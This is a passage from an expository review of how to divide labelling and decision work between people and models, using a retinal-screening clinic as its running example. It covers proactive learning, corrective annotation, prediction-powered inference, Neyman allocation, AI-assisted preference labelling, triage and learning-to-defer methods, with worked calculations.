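The scores above also assume that a request for a label produces a correct one at a fixed price. Donmez and Carbonell's *Proactive learning* (2008) identifies four such assumptions in active learning and relaxes all of them.

| Usual assumption about the oracle | How it fails in the clinic | What proactive learning allows |
|---|---|---|
| It is never wrong | A grader mistakes drusen for diabetic deposits | Oracles that make errors |
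| It always answers | A grader skips a difficult photograph | Oracles that may decline to answer |
| There is only one | A specialist and two trainees share the work | Several oracles, so the program chooses whom to ask as well as what |
| Labels are free or all cost the same | The specialist charges more, and some eyes take longer | Costs that vary |

The program now has to choose which example to send to which person. In a simplified case, suppose a specialist always answers and costs $4 per request, while a trainee answers 80% of requests and costs $1 per request. For photograph A, asking the specialist yields 1.12 ÷ 4 = 0.28 bits per dollar, and asking the trainee yields 0.8 × 1.12 ÷ 1 = 0.90 bits per dollar.

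A refusal wastes a dollar. The harm from a wrong label is harder to estimate, because the label goes into the training set and may make the model worse. If the trainee is right about photographs like A only 60% of the time, paying for the specialist could easily be the better choice. In most of Donmez and Carbonell's tests, choosing among several oracles worked better than relying on a single imperfect one.

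The clinic won't know these percentages at the start. *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* estimates each labeller's accuracy during labelling. In *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, Wray and Zilberstein have the program choose an oracle at each step and track how likely its existing labels are to be correct.

### When people choose what to correct

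People can notice confident errors that uncertainty sampling misses, because they can see the model's output and know what it should look like. Sporring compares several studies of tools that rely on this. In the four below, people chose which parts of an image to mark, but none directly tested those choices against a program's.

In the Crayons comparison of two learning algorithms, the ten users chose where to paint under both, so the large difference in time doesn't show whether they painted in good places. Fails and Olsen also gave no measure of statistical uncertainty. A later thesis, *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, points out that Crayons gave users no guidance about which pixels to label, and tested seven active learning methods for guiding them. Three designed for Crayons did about as well as the others with much less computation, which is useful in a tool that must respond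 immediately.

RootPainter trains models to outline structures such as plant roots in soil. As *New interactive machine learning tool for marine image analysis* explains, users mark clear examples in the first six to ten images, correct the model's outlines on further images until satisfied, and then let it process the rest. In the original study, *RootPainter* (Smith, Han and colleagues, 2022), two of the researchers trained models on three sets of plant images, once by correcting and once by labelling images densely, and spent the same time on each method.

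Sporring reports that the corrective models' measurements had an R² of 0.80, against 0.75 for dense labelling. R² is roughly the share of the variation in manual measurements that the model's measurements account for. With only six runs, the difference was not statistically significant, and dense labelling worked better for one user on root nodules. Both users always did the corrections first, so practice may have helped the dense labelling, or fatigue may have hurt it.

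In *RootPainter3D*, Smith, Petersen and colleagues (2021) report much larger savings. Before chest radiotherapy, doctors outline the heart on the cross-sections of a CT scan so that they can limit the radiation it receives. One physician outlined the heart in 933 scans by correcting a model that kept learning from the corrections. The last ten hearts took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand in standard clinical software. The manual method already saved some time, since the physician drew only every third cross-section and the software filled in the others.

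But the corrective method was slower at first, and only became faster per heart than the manual average after about 110 scans. A hospital with only 100 hearts to outline would probably have lost time. Some of the speedup may have come from the physician gaining practice as the model improved, and one person's times can't show how much time other doctors would save. The study also doesn't test how to choose which scans to correct, because the physician corrected all of them.

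Checking every scan proved worthwhile. Among the last 600, the model's outline was badly wrong for two patients, both with a large tumour next to the heart. A doctor who had stopped checking after a few hundred good outlines would have missed these errors. However, the corrected outlines matched the model's proposals more closely than they matched the outlines the same doctor drew by hand. This suggests that someone correcting an outline fixes clear errors but accepts doubtful borders they would have drawn differently.

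Pachitariu and Stringer (2022) present Cellpose 2.0, which outlines cells in microscope images. They had one annotator label five training images from each of two categories. The annotator either outlined every cell without help or corrected the outlines from a model that was retrained after each image. The table gives the number of cells the annotator had to draw, and some of its figures come from Sporring.

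| Method | Breast tissue | Cultured cells |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing every cell | 663 | 897 |
| Correcting a model that started from random values | 370 | 528 |
| Correcting a pretrained model | 167 | 158 |

Correction alone reduced the drawing by a little over 40%. Starting from a model already trained on other cells reduced the remaining drawing by 55% for the tissue and 70% for the cultured cells. The second reduction comes from earlier annotators' work, which isn't included in the table. The pretrained models were also much more accurate than those that started from random values.

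The same person labelled the training images and the three test images in each category, so the test measures how well the model learned that person's style. Pachitariu and Stringer show that annotators can differ greatly in style, for instance over whether to outline a blurred cell, even with the same instructions. The experiment can't show how accurate another biologist would find the model, or how many cells that biologist would have to redraw.

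### Pixels, clicks, objects and minutes

Counting only the cells an annotator drew leaves out the work of checking the rest. On the fifth image of cultured cells, the annotator drew 18 of 293 cells but still had to check that the other 275 needed no change. The time spent therefore probably fell by a smaller proportion than the count, which dropped from 897 to 158, though the whole process took only one to two hours per category.

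The number of labelled pixels is an even more misleading measure of effort. Fails and Olsen, quoted in Knox's course slides *Interactive Machine Learning*, explain that twenty images in Crayons contain over a million pixels. Users typically labelled around 100,000 of them, because they painted only where the classifier needed correcting. One brushstroke can label thousands of nearly identical pixels, so 100,000 labels may take only minutes.

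Clicks seem to be a closer measure of human work, but they don't all take the same time. Sporring describes a study by Benenson and colleagues (2019) in which 100 full-time annotators corrected outlines in three rounds, with up to four clicks in each. Deciding that an outline needed no clicks took about four seconds. Rounds with four clicks were faster than rounds with three, perhaps because annotators who used all four didn't have to search for a last small error. The average time per round also rose from 10.8 to 11.9 seconds as the remaining errors became smaller.

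Minutes are usually the best unit for a clinic that pays by the hour, but researchers have to decide which minutes to count. The RootPainter3D timings exclude any pause of 20 seconds or more, so half a minute spent studying a difficult border without touching the mouse would be left out. Saving time also may not clearly save money. In the XpertLoop study, correcting the model's outlines saved up to 48% of the time needed to outline tumours, but the estimated saving was $5.63 per examination, with a 95% interval from a loss of $7.26 to a gain of $26.09. That estimate excludes the cost of developing and running the system.

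Even labels that take the same time to make can differ in value. In another study that Sporring reviews, five annotators outlined organoids (small lab-grown tissues) with two tools, Cellpose and μSAM, averaging 0.7 seconds per object with each. The Cellpose outlines were more accurate, scoring 0.76 against 0.72. But on new images, the models trained on these outlines scored 0.42 for Cellpose and 0.51 for μSAM. A lab might therefore choose Cellpose if it needs only the outlines and μSAM if it needs a model for new images.

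A fair comparison should therefore give each method the same total human time, including inspection, and measure the results on independent examples. Of the four correction studies, only RootPainter's gave both methods the same human time, and it found no clear advantage for either.

### Does active selection still beat random selection?

Random selection needs no computation and produces a representative sample, so active learning is worth using only if it performs better. It doesn't always, even for models trained from scratch. The XpertLoop study trained 57 models on 1,941 medical scans from ten collections. According to Sporring, a rule combining entropy with size reached strong performance in fewer rounds than random selection, but entropy alone sometimes did worse than random, and the best rule depended on the collection.

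Many projects now start from a foundation model, a large model already trained on very broad data. This could weaken the case for active learning, because a model that starts out better gains less from any particular label. It could also strengthen the case by helping to choose the first batch. A new model's uncertainty scores aren't useful until it has been trained on some labels, but a foundation model can already group similar images. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) uses such groups to pick a varied first batch, then refines the choice with confidence scores. It notes that researchers have not fully explored how foundation models can help when the budget is very small, which is when the first batch matters most.

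*Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) reports a method that beat classic active learning by a wide margin on a collection of small photographs, where some classes were rare and some labels were wrong. The method used labels for 20% of the photographs. The margin was wide with either of two foundation models, though smaller with the weaker one. On new test images, however, the method did only about as well as a baseline that also used the foundation model's prior knowledge. Much of the gain may therefore come from the foundation model, and less from the choice of examples.

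For chatbots, the evidence is less favourable to active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studied training on comparisons between answers that the current version of the chatbot had just written. The active method looked for cases where the chatbot was uncertain, then filtered them by the difference between the two answers' reward scores. Random selection was hard to beat at the same budget, probably because a good chatbot's own answers are already varied and relevant, so almost any pair is worth comparing. The result concerns one way of training chatbots, and according to the paper, how well simple baselines do can depend on who or what judges the answers.

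When random and active selection are mixed, the results can depend on the model's design. *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?* (2026) tested several mixtures on image models, including pretrained and untrained versions of DINOv2. Results varied more between model designs when random examples were mixed with either low-confidence or high-confidence ones than when low- and high-confidence examples were mixed together. A mixture that worked for another hospital's model therefore may not work for a clinic's own.

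Random selection is weakest when the important cases are rare. If one photograph in 200 shows a particular disease, a random sample of 400 will include about two examples of it. A program that can find likely cases among the unlabelled photographs could give the ophthalmologist many more examples for the same effort. If every class is common and the pretrained model already separates them well, such a program helps much less, and a clinic could reasonably start by labelling a random sample.

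Active selection can also reduce the number of labels needed to test a model. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used a second model that needs little compute to choose test examples for language models, and compared the resulting error estimates with those from random samples. The second model didn't need retraining as labels came in, and was often smaller than the model under test. The method worked well on most of the four datasets, but the researchers traced one failure to many incorrect labels. A wrong label can make a model appear to fail on an example that was predicted to be easy, and when there are few test examples, each such label can distort the estimate. This is another reason for the eye clinic to have several doctors grade each test photograph, as Gulshan and colleagues recommended for different reasons.

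## How should labelling be divided between people and models?

Active learning assumes that there are many unlabelled examples and that a person can label only a few of them. A language model can now label all of them quickly and cheaply, but some of its labels will be wrong. People can then correct the model's labels instead of labelling from scratch, and someone has to decide how many corrections to pay for and on which examples.

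How to divide labelling between people and models depends on what the labels are for. A clinic that wants a single figure, such as the share of its patients with referable disease, can tolerate wrong labels if it knows how much they shift that figure. A developer who trains another model on the labels needs as many of them as possible to be correct.

### Correcting an average

Suppose the eye clinic wants to know how many of 100,000 stored photographs show referable disease. It could let its model grade them all, but the total would include the model's bias. Or doctors could grade a random 400 and ignore the model, which avoids that bias but gives only a rough answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. The clinic averages the model's labels over the whole collection, measures the model's average error on the photographs that doctors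 have also graded, and subtracts that error:

estimate = model's average on everything − (model's average on the sample − doctors' average on the sample)

Suppose the model flags 11% of the whole collection. In the sample of 400, it flags 40 photographs (10%), while the doctors find disease in 32 (8%). The model's rate is therefore two percentage points too high in the sample, and subtracting this from 11% gives an estimate of 9%. The doctors' labels alone would have given 8%, but the model flags a smaller share of the sample than of the collection, which suggests that the sample contains slightly fewer suspicious eyes.

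The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(variance of (model − doctor) / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

Here n is 400 and N is 100,000, so the second term is tiny. Suppose the model flags 40 of the 400 photographs, ten of them wrongly, and misses two diseased eyes. The variance of the difference is then about 0.030, while the variance of the doctors' labels is 0.074. The margin of error is 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 for the doctors alone. Without the model, the doctors would have to grade about 980 photographs to get the same margin. This assumes that the 400 are a random sample and that the model wasn't trained on them.

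Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on fully labelled datasets, hiding most of the labels. They counted how many human or laboratory labels a researcher would need to establish a finding, such as that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms.

| Subject | Labels needed with the model's help | Labels needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 316 | 799 |
| Spiral galaxies | 189 | 449 |
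| Gene expression | 764 | 900 |
| Amazon deforestation | 21 | 35 |
| Health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 |
| Income | 177 | 282 |

The saving ranges from 15% to 60%. In every application, an interval calculated from the model's labels alone missed the true value, so even a good model needed some human correction.

A poor model can make the basic method worse than ignoring the model, because subtracting its erratic errors adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives the model's labels an adjustable weight, λ:

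estimate = doctors' average on the sample + λ × (model's average on everything − model's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 discards the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased, and that a suitable λ ensures its variance is no larger than that of an estimate from the human labels alone. In the clinic's example, the best λ is about 0.74, which reduces the margin from 1.7 points to 1.5.

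The guarantee covers only the average, not individual labels. The clinic now knows that about 9% of the photographs show disease, but it doesn't know which of the 11,000 flagged ones are false alarms, so it needs a separate way to choose which patients a doctor should see.

### Neyman's rule for dividing the labels

A random sample gives every photograph the same chance of selection, though the model may be much less reliable on some of them. Survey statisticians faced a similar problem. Neyman (1934) set out the standard solution, now called Neyman allocation, in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, which studies how to sample from a population divided into groups, or strata. According to Fienberg and Tanur (1995), the paper was pivotal in turning sampling theory into practical plans for large surveys, although statisticians have disputed who first found some of the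 basic results.

In the version that allows for costs, which Poland's statistical office sets out in GUS's *Neyman allocation*, the number of labels for each group is proportional to:

weight × √(variance / cost)

The weight is the group's share of the collection. The variance is that of the human labels if people work without a model, or of the difference between the human and model labels if they are correcting one.

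The square root comes from diminishing returns. A group with weight W, variance V and n labels adds W²V/n to the variance of the overall estimate. One more label reduces this by about W²V/n² and costs c. The budget is well spent when the last unit of money spent on each group reduces the variance by the same amount, which happens when n is proportional to W√(V/c).

Suppose half the clinic's photographs are sharp and half are dim. The variance of the human–model difference is 0.01 for the sharp ones and 0.09 for the dim ones. If the model's errors in each group balance out, it disagrees with the doctors on 1% of sharp photographs and 9% of dim ones. The clinic should divide its labels in proportion to the square roots of the variances, which are 0.1 and 0.3. If every label costs the same, it should therefore label three dim photographs for every sharp one.

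If a dim photograph costs four times as much to grade as a sharp one, the second figure falls to 0.3 ÷ √4 = 0.15, and the ratio becomes 2 to 3. If each sharp photograph costs one unit, a budget of 1,400 units covers labels for 200 sharp photographs and 300 dim ones.

The rule saves more when the split it recommends is more uneven. If labels cost the same in both groups, 1,400 labels split 1 to 3 give as precise an estimate as 1,750 split evenly. If dim photographs cost four times as much to label, an even split would buy 280 labels in each group, and the variance would be only about 2% higher than with Neyman's split. The dim photographs should get more labels because the model does badly on them but fewer because they are expensive, and the two effects nearly cancel.

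### Learning the variances while labelling

The clinic can't apply the rule on the first day because it must first pay doctors for labels to learn how far the model differs from them. A pilot study large enough to give reliable variances would use up the budget. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, instead estimate the variances during the main work, so that each label improves the estimate and helps decide where the next label should go.

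They apply the method to surveys in which a language model predicts people's answers and real respondents correct the predictions. Their program begins by buying a few labels for every question, three in the experiments. For each question it works out the best λ and the variance that remains after the correction. It then calculates an index:

weight × (estimated variance + allowance for uncertainty) / (cost × n²)

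The program assigns the next label to the question with the highest index, updates its figures, and repeats until the money runs out. The allowance is large when a question has few labels, so the program keeps collecting labels for questions that may only look easy. Ye and colleagues put the weight inside the square root in their version of Neyman's rule because they minimise a weighted sum of squared errors across many questions, while the classical rule minimises the error of one overall average. The two versions agree when the weights are equal.

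A theoretical version of the program provably approaches the ideal allocation as the budget grows. In simulations with 100 invented questions, the practical version needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an even allocation to reach the same accuracy. Both allocations used the model's predictions in the same way, so all of the saving came from choosing where to put the labels.

The gain on real answers was much smaller. The researchers used 68 multiple-choice questions from a survey of over 2,000 people, and predictions by GPT-4.1 mini, which had received a profile of each respondent. They sampled repeatedly from the existing answers instead of running a new survey. Their program needed up to 4.5% fewer labels than dividing labels equally among the questions, but equal division was more accurate below about 1,650 labels in total, or 24 per question.

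Two features of the survey explain much of this. The variances ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, but the best allocation depends on their square roots, so the hardest question should have received only about three times as many labels as the easiest. For 26 of the 68 questions, the best λ was zero, mostly because the language model had predicted the same answer for everybody. Even a planner who knew the variances beforehand would have saved only 10 to 12% compared with a survey that divided labels equally among the questions and used no model.

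The losses at small budgets came mainly from yes-or-no questions. If nearly all the first respondents say yes, the variance looks close to zero, and the program stops buying labels while its estimate is still wrong. A larger allowance for uncertainty reduces the problem. For a short survey whose questions cost about the same, an even split is simpler and may well be better. The case for an adaptive program is stronger when questions also differ in cost or importance. When Ye and colleagues made importance, cost and difficulty vary together, the adaptive program's error was up to 40% lower than that of an even split.

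### Sending comparisons to a person or a model

Developers who train chatbots on comparisons between answers can also have a model make the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI judge prefers it. It reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarising and dialogue at much lower cost, but warns that the judge's bias or overconfidence can distort what the chatbot learns.

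Correcting an average doesn't fix the individual comparisons, so researchers try to find the ones the judge gets wrong. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) calls this routing, where people label selected comparisons and a model labels the rest. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related choice with a method that learns how to divide a fixed budget between correct labels and people's preferences between AI outputs.

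*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to look for GPT-4o's labelling mistakes. GPT-4o first labels every comparison, and the researchers train the reward model on those labels. They then rank the comparisons by how much higher the reward model scores GPT-4o's preferred answer than the other one. A large positive gap suggests that the label fits a pattern the reward model has learned from many other examples. A gap near or below zero suggests a difficult case or a mistake. The program reverses a label without human review if the gap is below a strongly negative cutoff, and people start with the cases just above that cutoff.

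The next reward model learns from the human labels and from the AI labels that seem most reliable. The human labels are each counted several times so that the more numerous AI labels don't outweigh them. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model relabels the whole collection. People labelled 6% of a collection of conversations and 7% of a collection of summaries. The reward model was 89.6% accurate on conversations, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o alone, and 88.0% accurate on summaries, compared with 78.8%.

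Xu and colleagues then trained small language models on each set of labels. The table shows how often another AI judge preferred these models' answers to those of a model trained only on demonstrations.

| Source of the labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling the selected 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
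| People | 55.7% | 60.2% |

These results look better than full human labelling, but the experiment used altered labels from existing collections instead of new human annotators. The researchers trained a reward model on all the original human choices, then reversed the choices that didn't match its predictions (25% for conversations and 20% for summaries). This may have removed mistakes, since models trained on the altered labels did better than models trained on the originals. But it also made the simulated annotator unusually consistent, and it required a complete set of human labels. A company that hired real annotators would probably need them to label more than 6 or 7% of the data.

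### Using human labels as examples

A person's label can also improve the model's labels for similar cases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to build a collection of 40 million comparisons, of which 26 million were kept for training. People first verified a small set. A reward model trained on AI labels was then tested against that set, and for each error the program fetched up to eight similar comparisons from the unverified pool. Language models labelled these, using similar comparisons that people had already judged as examples. After this stage had covered about a million comparisons, software processed the rest without further human work.

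The researchers compared several versions of the first round to find out which parts mattered. Filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be due to chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using them without examples, so some of the benefit of human work carried over to comparisons that nobody had read.

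The annotators' procedure also made a large difference. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes on the type of task and what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants for checking facts and code. The full procedure must take longer per label, but Liu and colleagues don't compare the versions at equal human time, so the test can't show which improves the score most per hour of human work.

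### Whose preferences need correcting?

An AI judge may predict some people's preferences better than others'. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, divide a budget of human labels among people as well as among comparisons. A small language model first predicts each person's choice, giving a probability p that they prefer the first answer. Three stronger models predict the same choice, and their average, μ, stands in for the unknown truth. The expected error is:

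μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the small model gives 0.5, the expected error is 0.25 whatever the stronger models predict. If it gives 0.95 and the stronger models average 0.30, the expected error is 0.63. The program would send the second case to a person first, although a query rule based on the small model's uncertainty would pick the first. The program can therefore find some of the errors that the small model makes with high confidence and that such rules miss.

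The program also gives extra weight to people whose preferences it predicts badly, or to a group that the developer chooses. With human labels for 20% of the comparisons, it recovered 75 to 86% of the improvement that a full set of correct labels would have brought. Choosing comparisons by the small model's uncertainty recovered 40 to 49%, and the best competing method recovered 50 to 59%. In absolute terms, the program's advantage over that method was at most about half a percentage point on the main measure.

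Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the people, with no extra weight for those the program predicted badly, gave that tenth over a third of the budget and made the labels less accurate for the others. The choice of weights had little effect on the trained model, though. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied the weights, no measure of the model changed by more than 0.13 points. These training experiments used written profiles with synthetic preferences in place of people, and real people may be harder to predict.

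### When the human label is uncertain too

All these methods treat the human label as the truth, but people don't always give the same answer twice. Respondents in Ye and colleagues' survey answered the same questions on two occasions. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, their two sets of answers agreed at 0.82, only slightly higher than the 0.76 for the language model's predictions. The model tended to do worse on questions that people answered less consistently.

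Averaging more labels reduces this kind of noise, but it can't remove an error that all the annotators share. If every doctor overlooks the same faint sign, the corrected estimate will leave it out too, and its margin of error won't widen.

### Errors where nobody looks

A model's mistakes may also be concentrated in a small group. Suppose 1% of the clinic's photographs come from an old camera, a tenth of those show disease, and the model misses every case. That is 100 missed patients in 100,000 photographs. A random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of including none of them. The estimate for the whole clinic would then be off by only a tenth of a percentage point, well within its margin of error, even though the model would be useless for patients photographed with that camera. If the clinic suspects the camera, it can treat those photographs as a separate group and have doctors grade 100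 of them, which should reveal about ten missed cases.

Routing can make such errors harder to find because it directs people away from labels that look reliable. In RLTHF, the reward model learns from GPT-4o's labels, so it may learn a consistent mistake and then score the wrong answers highly. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the labels that look most reliable, but these checks cover less than 0.1% of the data. Ding and colleagues' method has a similar weakness if the stronger models share the small model's mistake, because the expected error is then low. A developer can guard against both problems by reserving some of the human labelling for a random sample of the comparisons on which all the models confidently agree.

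## Which decisions should go to a person?

The eye clinic's doctors are just as short of time once the model is in use. The clinic could have a doctor read every photograph, let the model decide every case, or divide the cases between them. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) argues that debates about automation usually consider only the first two options. Even if the model does better than doctors on average, it can do worse on particular photographs. It may also be good enough to decide some cases even if its average performance is worse than theirs.

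### Choosing the cases and dividing the effort

Raghu and colleagues use "triage" for dividing cases between those the algorithm decides alone and those that receive human effort. They write the problem as:

minimise Σ g(x) over the cases in S + Σ f(x, kₓ) over the cases in T, with Σ kₓ ≤ B

S is the set of cases the algorithm decides alone, and T is the rest. On case x, the algorithm's expected error is g(x) and people's expected error is f(x, k), where k is the effort they spend on the case, measured for example in doctors' readings. B is the effort budget. Extra effort helps more on some cases than on others. For example, a second reading may catch a faint haemorrhage in one eye but change almost nothing for an eye that is obviously healthy.

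Suppose the clinic has 100 photographs and can pay for 100 readings.

| Photographs | Algorithm's error | One doctor's error | Five doctors' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 0% | 3% | Not needed |
| 40 moderate | 4% | 5% | Not needed |
| 20 difficult | 20% | 15% | 5% |

If one doctor reads each photograph, the clinic can expect 1.2 + 2 + 3 = 6.2 errors. If the algorithm decides everything, the expected total is 0 + 1.6 + 4 = 5.6, so full automation is the better of these two options. But if the algorithm takes the easy and moderate photographs, and the difficult ones get five readings each, the total falls to 0 + 1.6 + 1 = 2.6.

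To find such a division, the clinic can calculate a triage score for each photograph:

triage score = f(x, k) − g(x)

A high score means people would make more errors than the algorithm, so the photographs with the highest scores go to the algorithm. With one reading each, the scores are +3 percentage points for easy photographs, +1 for moderate ones and −5 for difficult ones. With five readings, the score for difficult photographs drops to −15. The number of readings available for each photograph depends on how many photographs the algorithm takes, so Raghu and colleagues try giving it different shares and recalculate the scores each time. For simplicity, they give every photograph in T about the same effort.

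Most of the improvement in this example comes from the extra readings. Sending each difficult photograph to one doctor would reduce the errors from 5.6 to 4.6 and leave 80 readings unused. Using those 80 readings on the same photographs removes another two errors. Doctors tend to miss the same faint signs, so the example doesn't assume that the five doctors make independent mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be wrong only 2.7% of the time.

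A clinic may consider an algorithm's mistake worse than a doctor's, perhaps because it is harder to notice and correct. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the algorithm's errors by a weight, λ. If λ is 5, the 1.6 errors on the moderate photographs count as 8. It is then better to have one doctor read each moderate photograph, with two expected errors in total, and to give each difficult one three readings. The algorithm still reads the easy photographs, because it makes no errors on them.

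### What triage achieved on retinal photographs

Raghu and colleagues tested triage on photographs that several doctors had graded separately. A group then discussed each photograph and agreed on a final grade, which served as the correct answer. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5%. Full automation reduced it to about 4%, and the best division of work between doctors and algorithm reduced it to about 3.5%. These figures are dated because they describe a model from 2019, and the last may be slightly too low because it is the best result from many divisions tried on the same test photographs. They still show that triage can help when the algorithm is better than doctors on average.

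Part of the gain came from the uneven spread of the algorithm's errors. It made none on roughly 40% of the photographs and far more than average on a small number of others. On about 5% of the photographs, the doctors were less likely than the algorithm to be wrong. The rest came from moving the doctors' effort to the photographs that the algorithm didn't take. The researchers simulated the doctors' extra reading by drawing more of each photograph's existing grades.

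A triage program has to estimate both kinds of error without knowing the right answer. Raghu and colleagues trained one small network to predict whether the algorithm's decision would match the doctors' majority, and another to predict whether two halves of a group of doctors would disagree. Disagreement is an imperfect substitute for error, because doctors can make the same mistake. Still, ranking photographs by the two predictions worked better than ranking them by the algorithm's own uncertainty, and both methods worked better than full automation or doctors alone.

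As a benchmark, Raghu and colleagues also ranked the photographs by the actual difference between the doctors' and the algorithm's error rates, which no clinic could know in advance. Errors fell considerably further with this ranking. They conclude that better predictions of when the doctors or the algorithm will be wrong might help patients more than another small improvement in diagnosis.

They also looked for a group of photographs that the algorithm could safely decide alone. Ranking by uncertainty produced an error-free group containing 35% of the collection, and the two networks produced one containing 44%. On a second collection with less reliable grades, the error-free groups were smaller, and in one of three training runs the photographs the networks ranked safest included two errors. A group with no errors in one test may therefore contain errors when a clinic uses the algorithm.

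### Learning to defer

Raghu and colleagues trained their diagnostic model first and worked out the division afterwards. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a rule that decides case by case whether the model or a person answers. The training data include the expert's past answers as well as the correct ones. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the loss of the whole system as:

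L(h, r) = average of [1(h(x) ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 1)]

Here h is the classifier, r is the deferral rule, y is the correct answer and m is the expert's answer. Each 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss counts only the classifier's mistakes when the rule keeps a case (r = 0) and only the expert's when it defers (r = 1), so it is the share of final decisions that are wrong.

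The best possible rule defers to the expert when, given the model's input, the expert is at least as likely to be right as the most probable answer. An expert can outperform even a perfect model of the photographs by using information the photographs don't contain, such as the patient's history.

An older approach, rejection learning, hands a case to a person whenever the model's confidence is too low, regardless of whether the person will do any better. Suppose the model is 60% sure about a blurred photograph and 85% sure about a sharp one, while the doctor is right about 55% of similar blurred photographs and 97% of similar sharp ones. If the doctor has time for only one, a rule based on the model's confidence picks the blurred photograph, which the doctor is more likely than the model to get wrong. A rule that compares the model's chance of being right with the doctor's picks the sharp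 one. The clinic can also add a penalty for each consultation, so that the model keeps cases where the doctor is only slightly more likely to be right.

Deferral is still limited because either the model or the person decides each case alone. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the model has one piece of information and the expert has another, and each is right half the time. Dividing the cases between them cannot raise accuracy above 50%, but a predictor that uses both pieces of information can.

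### Training the model and the rule together

A program can't easily minimise this loss directly, because a small change to the parameters usually leaves the number of errors the same. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. They add "defer" to the classifier's list of possible answers and train it to minimise:

−log p(correct label) − 1(m = y) × log p(defer)

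When the expert was wrong about a training example, only the first term counts, and training raises the probability of the correct label. When the expert was right, the loss also favors a higher probability of deferring. Suppose that 80% of photographs like this one show disease and that the doctor is right about 90% of them. The loss is lowest when the outputs are 0.8/1.9 for disease, 0.2/1.9 for health and 0.9/1.9 for deferral, or about 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47. Deferral has the highest output, which agrees with the best rule.

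In one-stage training, the program learns the classifier and the deferral rule together. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) defines two-stage training as the case where the classifier already exists and the program learns only the rule for when to use it.

One-stage training lets the classifier specialise. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, there are two groups of patients, and the expert is always right about the larger one. A simple classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and may do badly on each. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, the larger group can go to the expert and the classifier can fit the smaller one. In 200 simulations similar to this example, one-stage training beat a method that trained the parts separately by 6.4 percentage points on average. This gain required a version of the loss that didn't penalise the classifier for errors on examples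 the expert had got right. The standard version only matched the separate method.

One-stage training also needed less data in a test on everyday images. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, it reached 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for separate training. On about 25,000 tweets, the two methods performed about equally well.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) points out that a classifier trained this way is weakest on the cases it was supposed to pass on, which is a disadvantage when people are unavailable. If two of the clinic's doctors are ill, the classifier has to decide those cases anyway. Two-stage training is probably the safer choice for a clinic whose staffing varies.

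### Limited staff and unequal mistakes

If one specialist in a clinic is better than the model and every colleague on all cases, a rule that assigns each case separately will send all of them to that specialist. The clinic needs a rule that accounts for how much work each person can do.

Suppose a retinal specialist and a trainee each have time for one more photograph today. The specialist has a 95% chance of being right about photograph A, and the trainee 90%. For photograph B, their chances are 90% and 60%. A program that assigns A first gives it to the specialist and leaves B for the trainee, so the clinic can expect 1.55 correct answers. If the specialist takes B and the trainee takes A, the clinic can expect 1.80.

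Alves and colleagues' system, DeCCaF, plans a whole batch of cases in this way. One model estimates the correct answer for each case, and another estimates how likely each expert is to get it right. A solver then searches for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions that stays within everyone's capacity. Managers can change the capacities for each batch without retraining the models. The system can learn from ordinary work records in which only one expert handled each case, while many methods for teams require an answer from every expert on every training example.

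DeCCaF also accounts for some mistakes being more serious than others. When a bank screens applications for new accounts, wrongly rejecting an honest customer is usually less serious than accepting a fraudster. During training, DeCCaF weights each example by how serious a mistake on it would be. In the main setting, one missed fraud counted as much as about 18 false alarms.

They tested the system on a million synthetic applications, modelled on real ones, with nine simulated fraud analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It was significantly better than an earlier deferral method in five of six scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning cases at random. The sixth was one of two scenarios where false alarms added very little to that cost, and in both the system couldn't reliably predict when analysts would be right.

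Routing can also affect how managers judge their staff. A skilled analyst who gets the hardest cases may have a worse record than a colleague who gets easy ones. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would make the records comparable and provide new data for retraining.

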